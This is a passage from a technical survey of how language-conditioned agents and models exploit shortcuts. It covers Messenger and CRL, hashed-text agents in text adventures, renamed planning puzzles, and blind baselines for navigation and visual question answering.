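EMMA's design keeps the entity's symbol away from the layers that choose the move. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* tries to get the same result through training. In its method, CRL, an encoder takes an entity and the manual and produces a "concept" c, ideally something like "enemy", and the policy sees only the concepts. Nothing so far prevents the encoder from taking a shortcut of its own and labelling the mage an enemy whenever it appears, whatever the manual says. CRL therefore adds a penalty on the mutual information between the entity e and the concept c:

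I(e; c) = E[ log ( p(e, c) / (p(e) p(c)) ) ].

The mutual information between concept and entity is zero if the concept reveals nothing about which entity it came from. Suppose the mage and the dog appear equally often. If the encoder always labels the mage an enemy and the dog a goal, the label identifies the entity, and the mutual information is one bit. If the encoder follows the manuals, and the manuals make each entity an enemy half the time and a goal the other half, the mutual information is zero. In practice, CRL minimises an estimated upper bound on this quantity. A second penalty limits how much of the manual's text gets into the concept, to keep out irrelevant wording.

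The first penalty can conflict with accuracy if the training games are unbalanced. If the mage is never the goal in training, a correct "goal" label rules out the mage, so even perfect labels have some mutual information with the entities. The penalty then discourages the encoder from labelling everything correctly, so its weight has to be a compromise between accurate labels and low mutual information.

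CRL won 88%, 76% and 32% of test games on the three stages. When the researchers removed both penalties and kept the rest of the architecture, performance fell to about the level of earlier methods, so the penalties seem to matter more than the extra attention layers. The paper compares the 76% on stage 2 with 45% for EMMA trained directly on that stage, but EMMA had already reached 85% with its curriculum in 2021. CRL's achievement on stage 2 was to do fairly well without a curriculum. On stage 3, CRL won three times as many test games as EMMA, although it won only 43% of the training games.

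### How much remembered roles are worth

Messenger's test games can change both an entity's role and the other entities it appears with, which makes it hard to tell how much an agent gains from remembering roles. Zhang and colleagues separated these changes in their benchmark, MESSENGER-WM, which uses the stage 2 game. In its "NewCombo" test, three entities appear together for the first time, but each keeps a role and movement it had in training. In "NewAttr", the three entities have appeared together in training, but each has a new role, a new movement or both. "NewAll" combines the two changes.

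The researchers trained world models, which predict how a game will unfold, on about 100,000 recorded games. A new agent then practised inside each model's predictions, with an expert suggesting the best moves, before playing the real games. One world model received no manual. With the expert's help but no text, agents that practised in it averaged 0.75 of a possible 1.5 reward on NewCombo, where the entities kept their old roles and movements, but −0.41 on NewAttr and −0.21 on NewAll. In one NewAll game, the model without a manual predicted that a whale carrying the message was an enemy.

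Agents that practised in a world model with EMMA's attention averaged 1.01, 0.96 and 0.62. The manual added about a quarter of a point on NewCombo and nearly 1.4 points on NewAttr, so Zhang and colleagues would have underestimated its effect if they had run only NewCombo.

Another of their world models had most of the links between names and symbols from the start. They gave ChatGPT a list of the entities and their numbers (airplane: 2, mage: 3) and asked it which entity each sentence described. It identified all three entities in about 90% of games. Agents that practised in this world model still averaged −0.20 on NewAttr. Linking a sentence to the mage doesn't help much if the model then predicts the mage's behaviour from what mages did in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to ChatGPT's errors and to their own model having learned to extract names and attributes together.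 When they supplied the role and movement in standard words as well as the name, the average on NewAttr rose to 0.85.

### Agents that learn by predicting

Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, built Dynalang, an agent that also practises inside a world model but needs no expert. It learns to predict what it will see and read next and what reward it will get. Prediction gives it more to learn from than reward alone, because it can also learn names by watching how entities move. Dynalang made real progress on the stage 3 training games, where EMMA and two general-purpose agents made almost none.

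But txt2π had also done well in training on the earlier stages. The Dynalang paper doesn't report how the agent plays unseen Messenger games, so Nguyen and Lee retrained it with the published code and tested it on them. Their table lists its win rates as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, in the same columns as CRL's 88, 76 and 32. The table doesn't give the unit, but Dynalang's figures are probably fractions, meaning 3% or 4%, since as percentages they would amount to less than one win in a thousand games. Either way, Dynalang lost nearly every test game. Nguyen and Lee suspect it did so because it has no explicit mechanism for matching sentences to entities.

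Dynalang also provides evidence of how much agents depend on links among words. On stage 2, it did worse when it learned word representations from scratch than when it used those of T5, a pretrained language model. Lin and colleagues then trained it on the text of the game manuals before it played any games, which closed much of the gap. When they instead trained it on two million short stories written by GPT-4, it did better than with T5's representations. The stories had nothing to do with the game and did not link any word to a symbol on the grid.

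Nguyen and Lee built their own agent, LED-WM, on the same kind of world model, but with an attention mechanism like EMMA's. They also included each entity's movement in its query. At every step LED-WM computes

D = (direction from agent to entity) · (direction of the entity's last move),

where both directions are vectors of length one. D is 1 if the entity runs directly away from the agent and −1 if it comes straight towards it. Two planes with the same symbol can now have different queries, which EMMA's design ruled out. This is a prior in the broad sense, because the designers decided in advance that movement relative to the agent was what mattered. LED-WM also takes its sentence representations from a frozen T5.

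| Test games won (%) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, with curriculum (2021) | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| CRL (2023) | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| LED-WM (2025) | 100 | 52 | 35 |
| Oracle (2021) | 97 | 87 | 80 |

The table in Nguyen and Lee lists scores of 88, 95 and 22 for EMMA with curriculum, but these are its training scores from 2021, while the figures above are its test scores. LED-WM is therefore further ahead of EMMA on stage 3 than LED-WM's own paper suggests. LED-WM and CRL score about the same on that stage, and each wins fewer than half as many games as the oracle.

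LED-WM scored 52% on stage 2, which is odd because it never loses on stage 1. Nguyen and Lee suggest that CRL does better because it has a mechanism to counter two biases in the training data: the correlation between entities and roles, and the single mixture of movements (one chaser, one fleer and one entity that stays put). Another of their results suggests that the movements explain LED-WM's low score. It won 96.6% in a variant of the stage 2 test that kept the training mixture but still included new roles and new wording, so new roles alone evidently don't cause the drop.

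The movement feature may have given LED-WM a new shortcut. In stage 2 training games, only one entity flees, so a sentence about something fleeing must describe that entity, whatever name it uses. In the original game, each training description has a 15% chance of not mentioning movement, but an agent can match one sentence without it by elimination. An agent can therefore match all three sentences by movement alone in about 94% of training games. LED-WM could do well in training while relying only weakly on names, then struggle in a test game with two chasers, where it needs the names. EMMA had no movement in its query and had to match sentences by name, which would explain why it won 85%.

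Nguyen and Lee don't test this explanation, but their results on MESSENGER-WM fit it. Two entities can move the same way in that benchmark's training games, so movement is a less reliable guide to which sentence describes which entity. LED-WM averaged 1.31, 1.15 and 1.16 on the three tests, ahead of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with an expert's help. But MESSENGER-WM also has 1,536 different training games, compared with Messenger's 44, and that variety alone might explain the improvement.

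### Language models that play from the manual

A large language model can play Messenger without any training on the game. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gave several models the manual and a description of the grid, and asked for one move at a time. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 was the average of three experienced human players. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 0.90 and 0.87 on the first level, and 0.93 and 0.97 on the second. On the first level, where each game is worth 1 or −1, the scaled score is effectively the share of games won. The open model Llama 2 13B scored 0.12 on that level, less than an agent would get by picking an entity at random. *SmartPlay* doesn't report scores for the third level.

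GPT-4's scores look similar to EMMA's, but the two were given different tasks. Wu and colleagues described the grid to GPT-4 in words, such as "airplane 7 steps to your south", so it never saw the symbol 2. The prompt also explained the three roles and the rules, advised the model to match each object with a description, and warned that it might have to look for synonyms. This made the task closer to RTFM, with more varied wording. GPT-4 had to recognise that a "whale" in the manual was the "fish" on the grid, which it could do from its knowledge of English, without touching objects to find out what they were called. Wu and colleagues rate Messenger as requiring no learning from interaction.

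Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a higher score in this format would still mostly measure reading and navigation. To restore the original difficulty, an experimenter could replace "airplane" with "2" and let the model play a series of games, keeping earlier ones and their rewards in the prompt. The *SmartPlay* prompt keeps only the last two steps, so a model that worked out what the 2 was would soon lose the evidence.

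## Text games replayed with meaningless codes

Messenger keeps ordinary words and controls which entities they appear with. An experimenter can instead replace a game's words with arbitrary codes and leave the rest of the game unchanged. If an agent scores as well with the codes as another agent does with the words, the game doesn't require knowing what the words mean. The experiments in the next section remove the text, which is a bigger change because an agent given codes can still tell one from another.

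In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tried this with text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Zork I, for example, puts the player in a living room with a trophy case and a large rug. The command "move rug" uncovers a trap door, and "open trap" opens it. The words refer to things in a simulated world that the player only reads about, with no grid to look at. A human player might move the rug on a hunch that it hides something.

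### From words to random vectors

The agent in these experiments, DRRN (Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network), estimates the value of each available command a after reading the observation o:

Q(o, a) = g([f_o(o) ; f_a(a)]).

The encoders f_o and f_a are recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and condense it into a vector. Another network, g, uses the two vectors to predict the reward still to come, Q(o, a). Training shifts Q(o, a) towards r + γ max_{a′} Q(o′, a′), where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent favours commands with a high Q.

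Yao and colleagues trained DRRN on 12 games from Jericho, a benchmark of text adventures, and compared it with two agents that received less. One of them got only the name of the current location, such as "Living Room", though it still read the commands in ordinary words. The other got no words at all. A hash function h turned each text into an integer, and a random-number generator G used that integer as its seed to produce a vector:

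Q_hash(o, a) = g([G(h(o)) ; G(h(a))]).

These codes stay fixed during training, so only g learns. The same text always produces the same code, so the agent can recognise a situation or command it has met before. But the code for "open trap" contains no information about opening or traps.

Hashing also discards the similarity between texts. Recurrent encoders usually give similar vectors to two texts that differ by a word, so what the agent learns about one carries over to the other. The random vectors that hashing assigns prevent this. If each vector has 100 numbers, 95% of pairs have a cosine similarity between about -0.2 and 0.2, however alike the texts are (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated).

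### Scores without meaning

The averages below are shares of each game's maximum score. The final score is the mean over the last 100 episodes of training, and the best score is the highest the agent reached in any episode. Both are averaged over three runs.

| What the agent received | Average final score | Average best score | Pentari, final (of 70) | Zork I, final (of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
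| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 | 26.5 | 39.4 |
| Location name, commands in words | 0.12 | 0.35 | 21.7 | 29 |
| Codes only | 0.25 | 0.39 | 51.9 | 35.5 |

The agent with codes had a higher final score than DRRN on five games, the same score on six, and a lower one only on Zork I. Most of its lead in the average comes from Pentari. Without that game, both averages would be about 0.20, so it is safer to call the result a tie. All of the agents missed most of the available points. DRRN's best score in Zork I was 53 out of 350. None of the agents reached the later parts of that game, so the comparison is little evidence of how they would perform there.

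The best score of the agent with location names was close to the other agents' best scores, but it couldn't reach that score reliably. After the agent moves the rug, the location is still "Living Room", and only the list of available commands offers a hint that anything has changed. This agent could use the meaning of "open trap" but had trouble telling situations apart. The agent with codes could tell situations apart but couldn't use the meaning of words, and it scored twice as much.

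Yao and colleagues trained the agent with codes from scratch, so its score shows only that an agent can play these games at this level without knowing what the words mean. DRRN may still have used the meaning of the words it read.

### Why memorising is enough

The agents were trained and tested on the same game, in which most events happen the same way every time. Once an agent has moved the rug and opened the trap door, it only has to recognise the situation next time and repeat the commands, which it can do equally well whether it remembers "move rug" or a list of random numbers.

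Jericho also gives the agents a list of the commands that will have some effect. The games recognise about 2,000 words on average, and a command can have up to four, which makes 2,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹³, possible combinations, according to *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023). The list reduces this to a multiple-choice question. An agent that had to write its own commands would need either a great deal of luck or some knowledge of how people use objects such as rugs.

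Yao and colleagues tested whether chance events would make memorising less effective by changing the random seed in every episode. The thief in Zork I, for instance, could then turn up at different times, and the wording of some texts could change. In one run per game, DRRN and the agent with codes both averaged about 0.17. This makes the tie more convincing, but most of what an agent memorises remains useful, because a new seed doesn't move the trap door to another room.

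Moving an agent to another game is a harder check. Yao and colleagues froze the encoders that agents had learned in Zork I and trained only the rest of the network on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The agent with codes had nothing to transfer, since its codes are not learned, and it scored about 0.3 out of 7. DRRN scored lower, so whatever its encoders had learned about the language of Zork I was less useful in a closely related game than random vectors.

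A third agent scored about 1, compared with 0.4 for agents that trained on Zork III alone for ten times as long. This agent was a DRRN with an additional task called inverse dynamics. Given the vectors for two successive observations, it had to identify the command that came between them and write it out in words. Its encoders therefore had to preserve information about what commands do. The text of Zork I evidently contains something useful for Zork III, but DRRN's ordinary training did little to make the agent learn it.

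In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested the limits of memorising in six of the same games. They took an agent that read the text and also gave it codes for its location and for the latest description of each room. Its average score was 0.36, compared with 0.28 for DRRN. When they removed the text encoders and kept the codes, the score fell to 0.21. Without text, an agent given a code for the game's true state, including everything hidden from the player, scored only 0.22. Gu and colleagues conclude that language semantics matters after all.

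But the 2021 agent averaged 0.34 on these six games, although its codes also carried no meaning. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to that agent receiving separate codes for the observation, the inventory and the description of the location. Two situations with the same inventory therefore shared part of their code. When the whole state has a single code, a familiar room with its window now ajar is as new to the agent as a room it has never entered. The agents without text may have lacked a way to apply what they learned in one situation to a similar one, which doesn't necessarily require knowing what a window is.

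### People depend on familiar appearances

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made a similar change to a video game's pictures and tested human players in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. In their browser game, the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The instructions didn't mention the goal. Dubey and colleagues redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or rules, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

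| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for the dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden, along with those for platforms and ladders | about 20 | about 40 |

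Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original version, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. People had evidently used the pictures to work out what to do first. Misleading pictures slowed them down more than uninformative ones.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement-learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller version. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, and replacing objects with plain blocks or decoys made no significant difference to its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which is designed to treat similar patterns similarly.

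Comparing these players with DRRN isn't entirely fair. The experiment timed people's first completion of the game, when knowing that keys open doors helps most. DRRN's final score comes after 100,000 steps, by which time an agent that reads codes can make up for a slow start. People can memorise too, and many who played the version with every cue hidden reported that memorising was the only way they could finish.

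### Language models and renamed puzzles

Language models are closer to the human players, because they have already learned a great deal about how people use words. Researchers have used Blocksworld to test how much the models depend on this knowledge. Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges stacks of blocks. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that is on top of another "craves" it. The prompt states the rules in the new words, so the puzzle and its solutions are the same as in the original.

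Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared models on 600 small puzzles. The best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, but no conventional model solved even 5% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through many intermediate steps before it answers), solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When the renamed puzzles used random strings instead of odd words, in a more formal prompt, it solved 37.3%. On puzzles about deliveries, its success rate fell from 94% to 52% after renaming, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

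Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a translation of the odd words back into the ordinary ones, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles, compared with about a third in their original wording. If the model had been missing only the meanings of the words, the translation should have closed most of the gap. Perhaps the familiar words also prompt familiar sequences of moves, which a translation doesn't do.

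Newer models depend much less on the names. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They replaced every name with a random string.

| Tasks solved, of 360 | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
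| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

The planning program never uses the meaning of a name, so renaming does not affect it. Renaming also had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but the model needed substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). The familiar names therefore helped it more than the 14 lost tasks suggest.

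### Recognising the puzzle anyway

Gemini's score barely changed, but recognising familiar puzzles can't be the main reason it did so well. Unlike DRRN, Gemini has read about thousands of puzzles, so it may recognise one from its rules alone and solve it from memory under the old names. Its written reasoning consistently identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle this way, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never identified the other four. Yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the rest.

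Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe more thoroughly. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without the board. Another version adds 5 to every number, raising the winning total to 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made optimal moves 95.6% of the time in the ordinary game and 99.1% in this version, although it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. GPT-5 nano fell from 88% to 78.5%. The disguises had little effect on how well most models played, but these models wrote more before each move as the disguise became more elaborate.

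The summaries give only a lower limit on how often models recognised the game, since a model may recognise a game without mentioning it. A steady score in these experiments therefore shows that the model didn't need the game's usual presentation, but it may still have relied on its knowledge of tic-tac-toe.

### Misleading words and awkward codes

A drop in the score is also hard to interpret, because its size depends on what replaces the names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 Blocksworld puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the others. It did worst when the new names suggested a different, coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. Like Dubey's players, it had more trouble with misleading cues than with incoherent ones.

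*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) reports the same pattern in 35 games with formal rules. Models had to give the exact state of the game after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings, 58% with placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", and 52% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". The placeholders have no misleading meaning, but they may be easier to confuse than random strings because they look alike.

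Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, tested Claude Opus on another game, set in a vault where it had to find keys and open every door within a fixed number of actions. It played 40 games with each of three kinds of label. It won 26 games with single letters, 24 with pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand", and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r". With the strings, it forgot what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. With the nonsense words, it sometimes invented a fantasy plot and acted on it. All three kinds of label are meaningless, so a loss of meaning can't explain the difference between 26 wins and none.

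This makes it harder to accept the conclusion of Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens, and the success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 67.5% to 40%. They attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. But their scoring rejects any plan containing a name that isn't in the task, so a model that understood the puzzle but miscopied a token would also fail. Trying several kinds of code, as Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues did, would help to distinguish copying errors from failures to interpret the vocabulary.

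### Reading the rules or filling them in

A model that solves a renamed puzzle without recognising it must have used the description, because it can't know what "attack" does to blocks without reading the rule. Kharlapenko and colleagues found signs of this inside QwQ-32B. As the model reasoned, its internal vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. The researchers then took vectors from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, which raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. The vectors therefore seem to contain something the model uses, and not just a trace of having read the word many times.

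Success with the ordinary names is weaker evidence, because a model that knows what people usually do with blocks may hardly need the rules. Even a large drop in performance after renaming shows at most that the familiar meanings helped. The model may have used them to understand the rules or to succeed without them.

An experimenter could find out which by keeping the names and changing a rule. Świechowski and colleagues came across such a case by accident in a game about farmers. Its author had left out the rules that let players keep their goods from one turn to the next, so under the rules as written, a farmer who buys one commodity loses any others. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes, but when asked to work out the next state from the same rules, it let the farmers keep their goods. With the usual rules, this answer would have been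 correct, and nobody would have had reason to suspect that it hadn't come from the text.

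## Navigation and image questions with one input removed

Instead of replacing words with codes, researchers can take one kind of input away altogether and measure how much of the test the agent still passes. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, did this with agents that follow directions or answer questions inside simulated buildings. At each step, such an agent chooses an action

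a_t = M(V_t, L, a_{t−1}; W),

where V_t is what it sees, L is the instruction or question, a_{t−1} is its previous action, and W lists the moves open to it, which leaves out "forward" if it faces a wall.

To make a single-input baseline, Thomason and colleagues replace the visual input V_t or the language input L with zeros and train the model from scratch. The network keeps its architecture and number of parameters, so only the information differs. A model trained with pictures might fail without them simply because it was never trained on zeros, whereas a retrained model can learn whatever regularities the remaining input offers.

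A model's score with one input removed estimates the ceiling introduced earlier, the best score an agent can get from language alone or vision alone. This estimate is usually too low, because training can miss a regularity that another model would find. A high single-input score therefore shows that a test is flawed, but a test can still be flawed when the score is low.

### Following directions without seeing

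In the Room-to-Room task, the agent moves between camera positions in photographed homes from the Matterport dataset, following directions such as "walk past the bar and turn right". The table gives the percentage of routes on which each agent ended near the destination. All the trained agents also received their previous action and the list of possible moves.

| What the agent received | Houses seen in training | New houses |
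|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| Nothing (a scripted walk) | 15.9 | 16.3 |

In new houses, the agent without images did better than the one with them. Even the agent with neither images nor instructions beat the dataset creators' baseline, a scripted walk that picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward. People's routes follow patterns, such as a typical length and few left turns straight after right turns, and an agent can learn these from its own past actions. The full model's 19.6% is modestly better than the scripted walk, but only 2.5 points better than an agent given no instructions.

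The agents' ranking depends on how they are trained. Those in the table learned by "teacher forcing", in which the agent follows the correct route during training whatever it predicts, so it never sees where a mistake would have taken it. Under "student forcing", the agent follows its own predictions and is trained to choose the action that would put it on the shortest path to the goal. With student forcing, the full model scored 21.8% in new houses, against 13.9% for the agent given only instructions. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helped the full model connect what it saw with what it read. But 21.8% is no better than the 22.1% that the blind agent reached with teacher forcing, so the two are about level when each is trained by the method that suits it best.

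Under student forcing, the agent with images but no instructions succeeded on 30.6% of routes in familiar houses and 13.3% in new ones. It had probably learned where routes tend to lead in each familiar house, much as some robot policies carry on with a familiar task when they get no instruction.

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, repeated the experiment with two stronger models, called Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring.

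| Success in new houses (%) | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 40.5 | 39.7 |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 32.8 | 32.2 |

Student forcing evidently isn't enough to make images an advantage in unfamiliar houses. In familiar houses, images raised Self-Monitoring's score from 36.1% to 62.8% under student forcing. The training data contain only 61 buildings, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models learned what particular staircases look like, which doesn't help in a house with a different staircase.

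A blind agent, which receives no images, can still follow "turn left at the couch" if the layout allows a left turn in only one place, because it can only move between neighbouring camera positions. Blind agents do use the language, and arguably they ground some of it, since "left" refers to a direction and they go that way, but the word "couch" contributes nothing. An agent that finds the only available turning gets the same score as one that finds the couch, so the score overstates how much of the sentence the blind agent connected to the house.

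The sighted models did use their images, even though their average scores equaled those of the blind models. When Hu and colleagues averaged the predictions of a sighted and a blind Self-Monitoring agent, the pair succeeded on 46.9% of new routes, compared with 43.5% for two sighted agents and 41.0% for two blind ones. The mixed pair did best because its members failed on different routes. Success rose to 51.9% when the researchers added a third agent, which received labels from an object detector, and trained all three together. The images contained useful information that the original models used poorly.

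### Questions about a house

In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent has to walk through a simulated house to answer questions such as what colour the bathtub is. IQUAD is a similar dataset that uses simulated kitchens. Thomason and colleagues tested question answering separately from navigation. For EQA, they gave the model the last five images along the correct route, and for IQUAD, a complete map of the objects in the room.

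| Correct answers in new scenes (%) | EQA | IQUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Question and scene | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Question only | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Scene only | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Most common answer | 19.8 | 41.7 |

The full EQA model appears to gain 44 points from the question and scene together when compared with always giving the most common answer, but it gains 15 points over a model given only the question. The dataset was filtered to remove questions that were too easy to guess, yet one answer to a question was typically still about as likely as all the others combined; for example, half of the bathtubs were grey.

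The rooms in IQUAD are randomly generated, so the same question has different answers in different rooms. Two of the three question types have yes or no answers and the third has four possible numbers, so random guessing scores (50 + 50 + 25)/3 = 41.7% on average. The question-only model also scored 41.7%. At least for these models, randomising the rooms removed any advantage from using the question alone.

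Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, found that simple question-only models matched or beat the existing methods on EQA. In the comparison in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), the blindfold model again gave the most accurate answers of the earlier methods, although it navigated randomly. The paper defends the other methods on the grounds that they navigate much better, which "lends credibility to their actual QA performance". This doesn't quite follow. An agent that reaches the bathtub can see its colour, but its answering component may still output "grey" because bathtubs usually are.

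Conversely, a model can fail to navigate and still answer questions about the route better than chance. In *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a small current vision-language model searched for a target object in 200 episodes in simulated houses, then answered multiple-choice questions about what was visible along the correct route. It never reached the target, moved about one metre on average, and got stuck in 172 episodes. It still answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 33.0% expected from random guessing. The same model scored 45.4% with no images and 57.4% with images from the correct route.

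The tie between 45.5% and 45.4% is partly a coincidence. As with the navigation pairs above, the two agents were doing rather different things. On questions about whether something had been present, the blind model scored 57.5% and the moving agent 40.7%. On questions about whether something had gone out of view by the end, the blind model scored 36.3% and the moving agent 61.8%. The blind model's prompt also named the target's room, which the moving agent's question prompt didn't.

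Scores can be hard to interpret even when the model receives the right images. Some questions asked how many rooms the robot had entered, and in 69 of 116 cases the answer was the number of images supplied. A program that counted the files without opening them would score 59.5%. The model scored 68.1% with images from the correct route, but Garg and colleagues point out that the difference can't measure how much it used the pictures. On questions about objects that went out of view, the model scored 39.6%. For these, it was given the first and last images that contained the object but not the later view in which the object was gone, so a model that looked at them carefully had good reason to answer wrongly.

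### Two repairs for questions about photographs

Researchers have repeatedly tried to write questions about single photographs that can't be answered by guessing without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the original VQA (Visual Question Answering) dataset. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time, partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and tended to ask about things they could see, such as a clock tower.

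The answer has to be uncertain given the question. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset wouldn't help, because a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" nearly always gets a yes. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes by pairing each scene with a similar one that has the opposite answer. Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. They showed crowdworkers a question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original, and asked them to choose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture.

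A blind model that always gives the same answer to a question can be right about only one picture in such a pair, which limits it to 50%. The fix is incomplete, because the workers found no suitable picture for 22% of questions. Photographs of bananas that aren't yellow, for example, are hard to find. In about 9% of the remaining cases, the new answer was the same as the old one. Even so, a question-only model trained and tested on the new dataset, VQA v2, scored 43.0%, compared with 48.2% for one trained and tested on the original. The best model with images fell only from 60.4% to 59.1%, so its lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16.

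Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, kept the same pictures and questions but divided them differently between training and test. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, so that "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. As a result, "white" might be a common answer to colour questions in training, while "black" is the most common in the test. The new split is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

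| Correct answers (%) | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Best of the models with images | 59.7 | 36.3 |

As with the reassigned roles in Messenger, a model that relies on what it has memorized now does worse than one that has memorized nothing. The models with images also lost more than 20 points. Much of their earlier success must therefore have come from giving the usual answers.

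Of the two repairs, only paired pictures lower the highest score a blind model can reach. The test questions in VQA-CP still have common answers, though different ones from those in training, so somebody who knows how the split was made can pass much of the test blind. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a program that picks answers at random, with probability inversely proportional to how often each answer occurred in training for that type of question. The program uses only the first few words of the question and no image. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, better than every published method in the paper's comparison. It scored almost nothing on all other questions, because they have too many possible answers.

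Teney and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law, and it fits the law better than the red-cup rooms did. VQA-CP exposed models that relied on the usual answers, but then researchers began to design methods for it. Many of these methods pushed the model away from whatever answer the question alone suggested. Since VQA-CP has no separate validation set, most researchers also adjusted their settings on the test questions. If inverting the training answers raises the score, then choosing methods and settings by their score will tend to favor inversion, even if nobody intends it. When Teney and colleagues blocked an ordinary trained model's top-ranked answer, its score on yes-or-no questions rose from 43% to 82%.

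They recommend also testing the same trained model on questions with the old distribution, and they set aside 8,000 training questions for this. On the yes-or-no questions in that set, the model without its first choice fell from 79% to 44%, so it hadn't become better at using the images. Researchers had usually retrained their models on VQA v2 for this second test. Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly spread, so there was little bias to invert and the problem stayed hidden.

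### Blind scores of recent models

Current models bring much more knowledge to such tests than the models of 2017 did. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and without mentioning that anything was missing. They define a "mirage score" as

accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

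Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. They also tended to describe the missing image in confident detail and then reason from that description.

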